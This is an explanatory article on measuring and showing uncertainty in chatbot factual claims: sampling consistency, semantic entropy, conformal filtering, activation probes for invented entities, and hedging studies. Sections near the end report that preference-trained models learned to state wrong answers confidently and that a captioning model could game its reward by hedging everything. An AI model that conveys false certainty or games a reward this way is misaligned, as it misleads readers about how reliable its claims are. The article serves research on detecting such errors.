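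The software uses the same matching to highlight the words of any claim whose score falls below a cut-off, except those that also belong to a reliable claim. In the Anning biography, "She uncovered the first complete plesiosaur" belongs to both a reliable claim and a doubtful one, so the software highlights only "in 1828", the part a reader should check. This rule could leave an error in how facts combine unmarked, because each word of a false claim may also belong to some true claim.

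CCP added only 3% to 8% to the time needed to write and score 100 biographies, not counting the time spent splitting them into claims. Its main drawback is that it needs the probabilities of several alternatives for each word, which many companies no longer supply. Hidden reasoning would also undermine it, as it does raw token probabilities.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

Other methods need only the text. They have the model write several more biographies of the same person, with some randomness in its choice of words, and check which claims recur. The simplest score is the frequency:

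$$s(c) = \frac{\text{biographies that state claim } c}{\text{all extra biographies}}$$

Suppose the chatbot writes ten more biographies of Anning. All ten say she was a fossil collector, came from Lyme Regis and found the skull, so these claims score 1. Nine say she died in 1847. Eight mention the plesiosaur. Of those eight, four date it to 1823, two to 1828 and one to 1824, and one gives no date. The claim about the plesiosaur therefore scores 0.8, and the 1828 date scores 0.2.

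A biography that omits a claim lowers the claim's frequency as much as one that contradicts it. Anning had a dog named Tray, but perhaps only one in ten of the other biographies would mention it, so the claim would have a low frequency despite being true. Vashurin and colleagues left methods based on repeated sampling out of their claim-level tests because the sampled texts may diverge too much. Bouchard and colleagues include a variant that reduces the problem. For each extra biography, it estimates the probabilities that the text implies the claim and that the text contradicts it, then divides the first by their sum. A text that doesn't mention the dog then counts neither for the claim nor much against it.

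Farquhar and colleagues avoid omissions by asking about each claim directly. A language model turns the claim into six questions, and the original model answers each of them three times. Software groups the answers by meaning, together with the original claim, and computes the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings spread:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. When asked what year Anning uncovered the plesiosaur, the model might answer 1823, 1823 and 1824. Including the original answer, 1828, the groups have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.04. Four different years would give the maximum, 1.39. When asked where she came from, the model might answer "Lyme Regis", "Lyme Regis, Dorset" and "the town of Lyme Regis". These all mean the same thing, so the entropy is 0. The claim's final score is the average entropy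 across its questions, and a higher score means more doubt.

Entropy doesn't show whether the original claim agrees with the majority. If the original claim gives 1828 and all three new answers give 1823, the shares are 0.25 and 0.75 and the entropy is 0.56. If the original and two new answers give 1823 and the third gives 1828, the entropy is also 0.56, although the original claim is probably wrong in the first case and probably right in the second. The method also requires many extra answers. Six questions with three answers each make 18 per claim, or 108 for the Anning biography. Farquhar and colleagues found that most of the method's mistakes came from badly aimed questions.

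Jiang and colleagues take the frequency idea in another direction. They split several biographies into claims, merge the duplicates, and draw a network with a line from each biography to every claim it states. A claim's frequency is then simply its number of lines. They found that a different measure, closeness, works better:

$$C(v) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

$|V|$ is the number of points in the network, counting both claims and biographies, and $d(v,u)$ is the number of lines on the shortest path from claim $v$ to point $u$. This form of the equation applies when every point connects to every other by some path. A small network with three biographies shows the difference:

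| Claim | Biographies that state it | Frequency | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil collector | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Died in 1847 | A, B | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Plesiosaur in 1823 | A | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Plesiosaur in 1828 | C | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The two dates appear equally often, but 1823 comes from biography A, which also contains the widely shared year of death, while 1828 comes from C, which doesn't. This link to a widely shared claim gives 1823 the higher score, because its six distances add up to 15, compared with 17 for 1828.

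### Asking the model for a number

The most direct method is to ask the model to rate its confidence in each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 give each claim a number as it split the text into claims. Their instructions reserved 1 for obvious facts, such as that the Earth is round, and 0 for facts hardly anyone could know, such as an obscure person's birthday. The confidence score is the number GPT-4 returns, say 0.9 for the claim about the skull.

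This scale partly measures how obscure a fact is, and an obscure fact can be correct. An alternative is to ask whether the claim is true, repeat the question $K$ times, and use the share of positive answers:

$$s(c) = \frac{\text{number of "true" answers}}{K}$$

Seven positive answers out of ten give a score of 0.7. Researchers call this score P(True). When token probabilities are available, one can ask only once and use the probability of the word "True" as the score.

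### How well the scores find errors

Jiang and colleagues compared most of these scores on biographies of 100 people from the FActScore set. Their figures for discrimination (AUROC, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking) are as follows, with ten biographies per person for the methods that compare texts:

| Score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated while splitting | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
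| Number stated afterwards | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Frequency | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Closeness | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Comparing texts clearly beat asking the model to score its claims, at least for these models from 2023 and 2024. Scores that the model gives while splitting the text into claims are nearly worthless, but asking for them in a separate step works much better. Adding these later scores to the frequencies raised GPT-3.5's result from 0.85 to 0.88, probably because it separated claims with equal frequencies. It made no difference for GPT-4.

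Closeness beat frequency for all three models. But Bouchard and colleagues (2026) found that checking each claim directly against the extra texts did as well as or better than more complex methods, including those based on networks and on questions. Ties may explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues counted a biography as either stating a claim or not, so many claims had the same frequency, and closeness could separate them. Bouchard and colleagues used a probability for each comparison, which already gives finer scores. Since direct checking needs no merging of claims and no network, it looks like the better default.

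CCP's figures are lower. Fadeeva and colleagues used the verdicts of FActScore's automatic checker as the correct answers, and CCP scored 0.66 for Mistral 7b, 0.66 for Vicuna 13b, 0.71 for Jais 13b and 0.58 for GPT-3.5. Multiplying the raw token probabilities scored 0.59, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.54 for the same models in that order. GPT-3.5's result may be weak because OpenAI supplied only five alternatives per word.

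This doesn't show that CCP is much worse than frequency, because the two tests used different kinds of people and claims. Fadeeva and colleagues chose very famous people, and no more than 29% of any model's claims were wrong. Jiang and colleagues chose people models often make mistakes about. They also scored claims pooled from five biographies, which would include invented claims that appear in only one of the five, and frequency catches those easily.

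The automatic checker also makes mistakes. The best versions of Min and colleagues' checker came within two percentage points of the human figure for a model's overall score, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that score. Fadeeva and colleagues found that their checker was right on 77% of 100 single claims that people had also labelled. Measured against the human labels, CCP scored 0.78 on those claims and the checker scored 0.72, although the checker could look things up in Wikipedia. This is encouraging for CCP, but the sample is small, with only 100 claims and a minority of them wrong.

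In its original tests on short questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, scored 0.69, and P(True) scored 0.70. Semantic entropy also ranked errors better than P(True) or asking directly whether each claim was likely to be true on 150 biographical claims from GPT-4, 45 of which were wrong.

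All these figures measure discrimination. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test calibration, and Jiang and colleagues set it aside because they wanted to remove false claims, for which a good ranking is enough. There is good reason not to print the raw scores as percentages, since a frequency of 0.1 doesn't mean that the dog's name has a 10% chance of being right, and a frequency of 1 doesn't make the claim about the skull certain. The correction that Vashurin and colleagues describe would help, but it requires labelled claims much like those that readers will see.

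### When every answer repeats the same mistake

In the Anning example, checking frequency reveals the wrong year but not the false claim that she found the skull. All ten extra biographies credit her with the find, perhaps because many popular accounts do, so the claim scores 1. Sampling more biographies wouldn't help, because if the model makes this claim 98% of the time, the frequency will settle at 0.98. The entropy is close to 0 for the same reason, CCP is high because "Joseph" has little probability, and the model will probably say it is sure. All these scores measure how strongly the model favors an answer, so they can all look good when the answer is wrong.

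Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They explicitly exclude errors that a model has consistently learned from its training data. The method's good results suggest that confabulations were a large share of the errors made by models of the time. The results don't show that this is still true, because the errors that remain as models learn more could be of either kind.

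Comparing different models can expose some of the repeated errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compute two averages. One is the similarity among a model's own answers, $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$, and the other is the similarity between its answers and those of other models, $\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. From these they get

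$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{own}}, \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}, \qquad U_{\text{between}} = U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}$$

Suppose the chatbot always answers "Mary" when asked who found the ichthyosaur's skull, so its own uncertainty is 0. A second model always answers "Joseph", and a third gives each name half the time. If two answers have a similarity of 1 when the names match and 0 when they differ, the chatbot's average similarity is 0 with the second model and 0.5 with the third, which averages to 0.25. Disagreement between the models is 1 minus that average, or 0.75. Adding the chatbot's own uncertainty of 0 gives a total uncertainty of 0.75.

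Hamidieh and colleagues tested the idea on five small open-weight models from different companies and ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summaries. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, the models disagreed with each other markedly more on wrong answers than on right ones. This difference shrank as a model's own answers became more varied, so comparing models helps most when one model is consistent but wrong. With the same total number of answers, two from each of five models ranked errors better than ten from one.

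These experiments scored whole answers. For a biography, one could turn each claim into questions, as Farquhar and colleagues do, and put them to several models. The method works best when a question has only one right answer, as most questions about biographical facts do. But models are trained on much the same web pages, so they can share the same errors. If they all answer that Mary Anning found the skull that Joseph found, the disagreement will be 0. A model that alone answered "Joseph" would get a worse score for being right. Catching this kind of error requires outside evidence, such as a check against web pages, or perhaps a detector trained to read the model's internal state.

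### Removing claims until the rest is right

Ranked claims still need a cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto choose it with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to keep a system's error rate below a chosen level. They remove every claim at or below the cut-off and have a language model join the remaining claims into a new text. Their target applies to whole answers, so at 80%, four out of five shortened biographies should contain no false claims. This is far stricter than having 80% of claims right.

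The procedure starts with biographies in which people have labelled every claim. For each one, it finds the highest score of any false claim, because a cut-off at that score removes all the false ones. With $n$ labelled biographies and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, it sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine labelled biographies, one of which has no false claims and counts as 0. The sorted scores are

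$$0,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.6,\ 0.7,\ 1.0$$

For a target of 80%, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $k$ is 10 × 0.8, or 8. The eighth score is 0.7, so the system removes every claim that scores 0.7 or less. This cut-off meets the target because the highest score among a tenth biography's false claims is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the order. In eight of them, that score is no higher than 0.7, so the system removes every false claim.

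With the frequencies above, the system would delete the 1828 date from the Anning biography and keep everything else, including the false claim about the skull, which scored 1. This biography would be among the fifth that the guarantee allows to fail, and a reader could not tell this from the text.

At a stricter target of 90%, $k$ is 9 and the cut-off rises to 1.0, which deletes every claim in every biography. Nine examples can't support any target above 90%. The guarantee holds even for random scores, because the cut-off rises until enough biographies are free of errors, but poor scores would remove much more of the true text.

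The guarantee depends mainly on exchangeability, which means that the new biography must come from the same source as the labelled ones, so that any order of the ten would have been equally likely. A cut-off set on biographies of famous scientists therefore carries no guarantee for those of minor footballers. Even when the assumption holds, the 80% is an average over people and over possible sets of labelled examples. Biographies of obscure people could contain errors much more often than average, while those of famous people contain them less often. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 biographies, and when they repeatedly set the cut-off on half and tested it on the other half, the share without errors varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

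Only about a quarter of GPT-4's original biographies were free of false claims. Raising that share to 80% with frequency scores meant removing about half of all claims, including many true ones. Other tasks required removing a smaller share of the output, because GPT-4's original answers contained fewer errors. On ordinary search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the steps produced the same increase.

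The claims that remain tend to be general. The biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, lost his date and place of birth and a false claim about award nominations, but kept his profession, newspaper and teaching. A biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera lost every claim, and the system instead advised the reader to use a search engine.

A developer could mark the doubtful claims instead of deleting them. The same guarantee would then cover the unmarked claims, and readers could decide whether to check the rest. In these biographies, however, about half the claims would be marked.

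Jiang and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by pooling claims from several biographies. They keep the claims with high closeness scores and have the model write a new biography from them, which can include reliable facts that the first answer omitted. In their test with GPT-3.5, when 95% of the remaining claims were right, the new biographies contained 70% more true claims than those from the best competing method.

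## Detecting invented names and dates while the text is being written

Splitting an answer into claims and comparing it with ten others takes time and produces scores only after the answer is complete. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that works while the model is still writing. It uses the model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes internally for each token, to estimate how likely the token is to be part of an invented detail.

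The detector looks for wrong entities (names, places, dates, figures and citations) rather than wrong claims. Software can extract a claim only from a finished sentence, and it often rewords the claim. An entity is a fixed stretch of tokens, so a label on the entity applies directly to its tokens.

### Labelling by web search

The detector learns from long answers in which someone has already marked the invented entities. To get these, Obeso and colleagues took an existing set of 2,280 prompts and wrote about ten times as many new ones, on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark American court cases. They ended each prompt by asking for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to invent them.

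Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, then copied out every entity in each answer word for word, searched for evidence, and labelled the entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". A real name in the wrong place counted as unsupported. The researchers treated entities with either of the last two labels as invented. They also discarded any entity whose words did not appear in the answer, because the labelling model occasionally made up entities. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the training set.

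The labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 81% of them but also marked 16% of the correct entities as invented.

### A weighted sum for every token

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of activations. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, here about 95% of the way up the stack, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

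$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations for token $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. If there were three activations instead of thousands, with values 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 and weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum would be 2.4. With $b$ = −1.4, the total is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73.

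Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A wrong entity can contain correct tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the "02" is false. Training therefore begins by grading the probe on every token and gradually shifts to grading it on the highest-scoring token in each entity. That highest score is also the score for the whole entity. If a model writes "1828" as "182" and "8", and these score 0.15 and 0.72, the date scores 0.72.

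The model already computes the activations to choose its next token, so the probe adds only one weighted sum per token. Once trained, the probe needs no extra answers or web searches, and a colour can appear on a date as soon as the model has written it.

A second version of the detector adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the model's layers. Training these changes the model's activations, which makes errors easier to detect. But the model also uses those activations to generate text, so its answers change too. Without any safeguard, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 71% to 63%, and an AI judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36% of the time. Penalizing departures from the original token probabilities removed the damage and barely reduced detection performance. The LoRA results below come from a version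 with a weaker safeguard, whose answers the judge rated no better than those of the unprotected version.

### How many errors the probes catch

Obeso and colleagues concentrated on two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. These are the larger model's results, with AUROC first and then the share of errors caught when the detector also flags 10% of correct items:

| Score | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
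|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71, 30% | 0.64, 24% | 0.81, 50% | 0.78, 43% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71, 39% | 0.60, 26% | 0.81, 55% | 0.79, 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.87, 65% | 0.87, 65% | 0.95, 86% | 0.86, 69% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90, 72% | 0.91, 71% | 0.98, 95% | 0.88, 65% |

On long answers, the probes catch about twice as many errors as the older scores for the same number of false alarms. Three other models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B) gave similar results, with AUROCs on the factual answers of 0.82 to 0.85 for linear probes and 0.87 to 0.89 for LoRA probes. Asking the two Llama models whether one of their own sentences contained an error worked much worse on long answers, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68.

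The medical and mathematical results are the most surprising, because the training set included neither the medical test's questions nor any mathematics. A probe trained on long answers also did fairly well on trivia, but one trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, so the expensive labelling of long answers seems hard to avoid.

The lead over semantic entropy may be partly due to how the researchers adapted it. They had the model continue the text ten times from just before each entity, and a continuation can move to another subject. Farquhar and colleagues avoid that problem by asking direct questions. The researchers also left out claim frequency, which did well on biographies. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues report a more modest advantage: probes perform about as well as methods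 that need many samples, while using much less computation.

Probes don't always outperform a model's output probabilities. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of seven small models, confidence scores from the output did better than linear probes on every model with more than 410 million parameters. Obeso and colleagues report one similar result, on trivia, where the spread of Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92.

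### Acting on the score before the answer is complete

Software can use the scores to interrupt the model. In a test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token scored above 0.5 and had it decline to answer. Wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from 21 to 10. The researchers consider that loss of right answers too large for practical use.

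Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use a less drastic method with Google's Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds entities in the text, and a second flags those likely to be invented. The software then prompts the model in a separate exchange to keep, retract or correct each flagged detail, and can insert the reply into the answer. The researchers also used probes to grade these replies and trained the model on the grades. Together, these steps cut invented details by 58%, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked the answers on the web. Most of the reduction came from inserting the corrections, because the model then invented fewer details in the rest of the answer.

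### What a highlight is worth when errors are rare

Suppose a detector catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. In 200 claims, 20 of them false, it catches 14 and raises 18 false alarms, so 14 of its 32 flags are right. If only 4 of the 200 are false, it catches about 3 and raises nearly 20 false alarms, so about 3 of 22 flags are right, although the detector's error rates are the same.

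*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the general formula, which in slightly different notation is

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of claims that are false, $r$ is the share of false claims that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of true claims that it flags. With the figures for Llama 3.3 70B's long factual answers, treating each entity as a claim, the formula gives:

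| Score | Flags that are right, 20 of 200 false | Flags that are right, 4 of 200 false |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 25% | 6% |
| Semantic entropy | 30% | 7% |
| Linear probe | 42% | 12% |
| LoRA probe | 45% | 13% |

Strong current models may make even fewer errors than assumed in the right-hand column. The news site Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's own tests, 0.8% of the claims by GPT-5.2 with reasoning were wrong on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. If the LoRA probe worked as well on that model as on Llama, about one in 18 of its flags would be correct.

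As models make fewer errors, a growing share of highlights will be false alarms unless detectors also improve. Suppose 2% of claims are false and a detector catches 70% of them. For half of its flags to be right, it can wrongly flag only 1.4% of true claims, compared with 10% here. Designers can raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more errors.

Prasad and colleagues' detector is stricter. When it ran while the model was writing, 85% of its flags were right, and it caught 56% of the errors. A smaller share of its flags would be right in text with fewer errors. About 23% of the entities in their data were unsupported. If errors were as common in the live test, the detector flagged roughly 3% of the supported entities. At the same rates, a text with 4 errors in 200 claims would get about 8 flags, 2 of them right.

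Percentages beside the highlights would go wrong in the same way. If a calibrated probe gives an entity a 70% chance of being invented in text where a quarter of entities are false, the same evidence implies only about a 13% chance where 2% are false. A developer would have to recalibrate the probe for each model, and probably for each subject. In *HalluScan* (2026), the error rate of small models ranged from 2.5% on common-sense questions to 93% on questions designed to mislead.

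Other kinds of checker have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates AI systems that look for faulty entries in reference lists, and estimates that if 2% of entries were faulty, only 4% of the entries GPT-5.1 flagged would be faulty.

Even so, a reader who checks only the 22 flagged claims, 3 of which are wrong, finds about 70% of the errors with 11% of the effort of checking all 200. This helps an editor who intends to check the text anyway. A casual reader who looks up the first five highlights and finds nothing wrong will probably stop looking, like the programmer who dismissed coloured tokens as noise.

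### Errors that the probes miss

Some false statements contain no false entity. According to one answer in the study, the US Senate never ratified a treaty because of opposition from Senator Henry Jackson. The senator is real, so any error is in the claim about him. The labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probe had some training on them, but Obeso and colleagues don't claim that it detects them reliably. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot errors in text, also finds wrong relations harder to detect than wrong entities.

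The method is also not meant to detect errors of reasoning, despite its good results on mathematics. Those results show that the probe can often distinguish a wrong solution from a right one, which is easier than finding the faulty step. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a later detector that updates its estimate at each step of a chain of reasoning.

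Mistakes in the labels limit both the training and the tests. Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the web search missed, and some apparent catches may be true details. If the labelling process worked as it did on the Wikipedia passages, and 4 of 200 entities were false, it would label about 3 of the false ones and 31 of the true ones as invented. More than nine in ten of those labels would be wrong, so training a probe for an accurate model, which makes few errors, will require much better labels.

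The most serious gap concerns errors that come from a model's strong learned associations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had two small models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may write "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with that city. To separate such errors from guesses, the researchers blocked information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A large change meant the answer depended on an association with the name.

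For Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token distinguished correct answers from guesses with an AUROC of 0.93, but distinguished correct answers from errors of association with an AUROC of only 0.69. Token probability scored 0.86 and 0.49, so it was no better than chance on the second task. The activations apparently indicate whether the model is recalling something much more reliably than they indicate whether what it recalls is true. Errors of association made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. Cheang and colleagues did not test long answers, but their results suggest that a probe would probably give a low score to the claim that Mary Anning found the skull, which the methods based on repeated answers also missed.

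### Who can use a probe

A probe needs the model's activations, which outside developers can get only from open-weight models. The company that runs a closed model could build a probe into it.

They could instead pass the finished text through an open-weight model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues tried this with their five models, and AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a probe scored another model's text. However, all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a large model states correct facts that a smaller one has never learned. An open-weight model checking a much stronger closed one might therefore raise more false alarms on text that contains fewer errors.

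## Hedging inside the sentence: medical answers that say "I'm not sure"

A hedge is wording that expresses doubt, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Any chatbot can write one, and it needs no special display. It also stays with the claim when someone copies the text into an email, unlike colour used to mark a date. Hedges help only if readers respond to them sensibly and the model puts them on the right claims.

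### Eight medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how people respond to medical answers that express uncertainty. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer unaided. Participants could use any source they liked, and most also saw an answer from "AI system A". The answers were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

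One group saw plain answers. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
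|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and raised their accuracy, all by statistically significant margins. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could be due to chance. The gain in accuracy came from the questions the AI got wrong. On those, people were right 33% of the time with plain answers, 48% with first-person hedges and 65% with no AI, so first-person hedges recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost with plain answers.

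Random hedges could help only because the AI was wrong so often. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 4 when the AI was right. If those effects carried over to a better system, random hedges would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 70% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be 57%. A chatbot that is usually right therefore has to target its hedges to the answers it gets wrong.

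The wording seems to have affected what people blamed for the system's doubt. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. More people in the impersonal group blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. Someone who blames the system has reason to distrust its other answers too. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 44% of the first-person group's answers were still right, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges.

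Still, the case for first-person hedges over impersonal ones is weak. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement, accuracy or confidence. They differed only in willingness to use the system, which was lower with first-person hedges. A company might not want that effect, even if its users made fewer mistakes.

### Hedges that follow the model's confidence

Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested hedges based on the model's internal confidence (UC Irvine, 2025). They showed 301 people AI answers to exam questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's ordinary explanations, people consistently overestimated its accuracy. When the explanations included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", people's estimates moved closer to its actual accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations also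 made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trivia game about obscure capital cities in which players chose whether to rely on an AI character's answer or look it up later. Players relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time, whether it expressed certainty or simply stated an answer. When it hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model that never hedges therefore sounds sure of every answer, because readers take plain statements as confident ones.

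Other players went through 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. When the character hedged only on wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the character gave five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds. Even in the rounds where its wording was accurate, those players chose correctly only 86% of the time. When the character instead hedged needlessly on five right answers, players chose correctly in 98% of the accurate rounds. These figures are rough because each version had only 25 players, but they suggest that false certainty does more lasting harm to players' choices than needless hedging.

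### Where models put their hedges

Left to themselves, models hedge much less accurately than that. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of thousands of hedged sentences and trained a small model to estimate how confident a sentence sounds. They then compared that confidence with whether the answer was right. For GPT-5 mini, calibration error (where 0 is perfect) and AUROC were:

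| Questions | Ordinary prompt | Told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.48, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.25, 0.54 | 0.21, 0.60 |
| PopQA | 0.29, 0.57 | 0.23, 0.67 |

On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the model's ordinary wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The higher AUROC on SimpleQA may come partly from refusals, which the researchers counted as zero confidence. Telling the model to hedge helped on all three sets, though the percentages it gave when asked ranked answers better on the last two.

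A model could also use hedges consistently but in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever its confidence is around 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this pattern in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and taking the share that did not contradict it. They defined a hedge's meaning, for a given model and task, as the average confidence across all sentences containing it.

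For GPT-5, these averages predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.11 on the same kind of task, but 0.26 on a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors of only 0.08 and 0.12, probably because all its hedges had nearly the same average. This makes confidence easy to predict, but it also makes the choice of hedge uninformative. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B.

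### Why models learned to sound sure

Part of the cause is training on people's preferences, in which a reward model built from people's choices between pairs of answers scores what the chatbot writes. Zhou and colleagues gave one open reward model a question about a capital city and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. The replies stopped before giving an answer, so correctness did not affect the scores.

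The human comparisons behind that reward model showed a much milder bias against hedges, which appeared in 5.0% of the texts people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. The reward model may have exaggerated this small difference. Zhou and colleagues also found that pretrained models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models trained on preferences did the reverse. Among the 2023 chatbots they tested, 47% of answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

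Later models show the same bias. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Correcting the scores reduced the bias in every model. Besides preference training, the text a model learns from also influences hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the frequency of hedges in training text varies by subject, so a model may hedge on a subject because texts about it usually do.

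Removing the penalty altogether can lead to the opposite fault, too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, rewards captions with fewer errors, and a model could exploit this by putting "possibly" in front of everything. The method therefore sets a limit on hedges based on the caption's length and cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge over the limit. Five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The software counts phrases from a list, so it penalizes justified hedges as much as empty ones.

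### Training a model to hedge claim by claim

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to place hedges within long answers. They had a model write biographies and other factual texts, then used GPT-4o to split the texts into claims and check each one against outside sources. GPT-4o rewrote many of the false claims as admissions of ignorance, such as "I am not sure when she was born", kept the true claims unchanged, and combined them all into a new text. It also produced bad examples that hedged true claims and kept false ones.

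Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the good examples. It then learned from pairs of texts to prefer the good version to the original, and the original to the bad version. These are the average results per biography for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Wrong claims | 27.9 | 6.5 |
| Hedged claims | – | 6.3 |
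| Share of unhedged claims that are correct | 39% | 65% |

For Llama 3 8B, the share of correct claims rose from 52% to 71%, but hedging explains only part of the improvement. Mistral's biographies lost 21 wrong claims and gained 6 hedged ones, so at least 15 wrong claims disappeared without being hedged. The biographies also became about a third shorter, so much of what the model learned was to say less.

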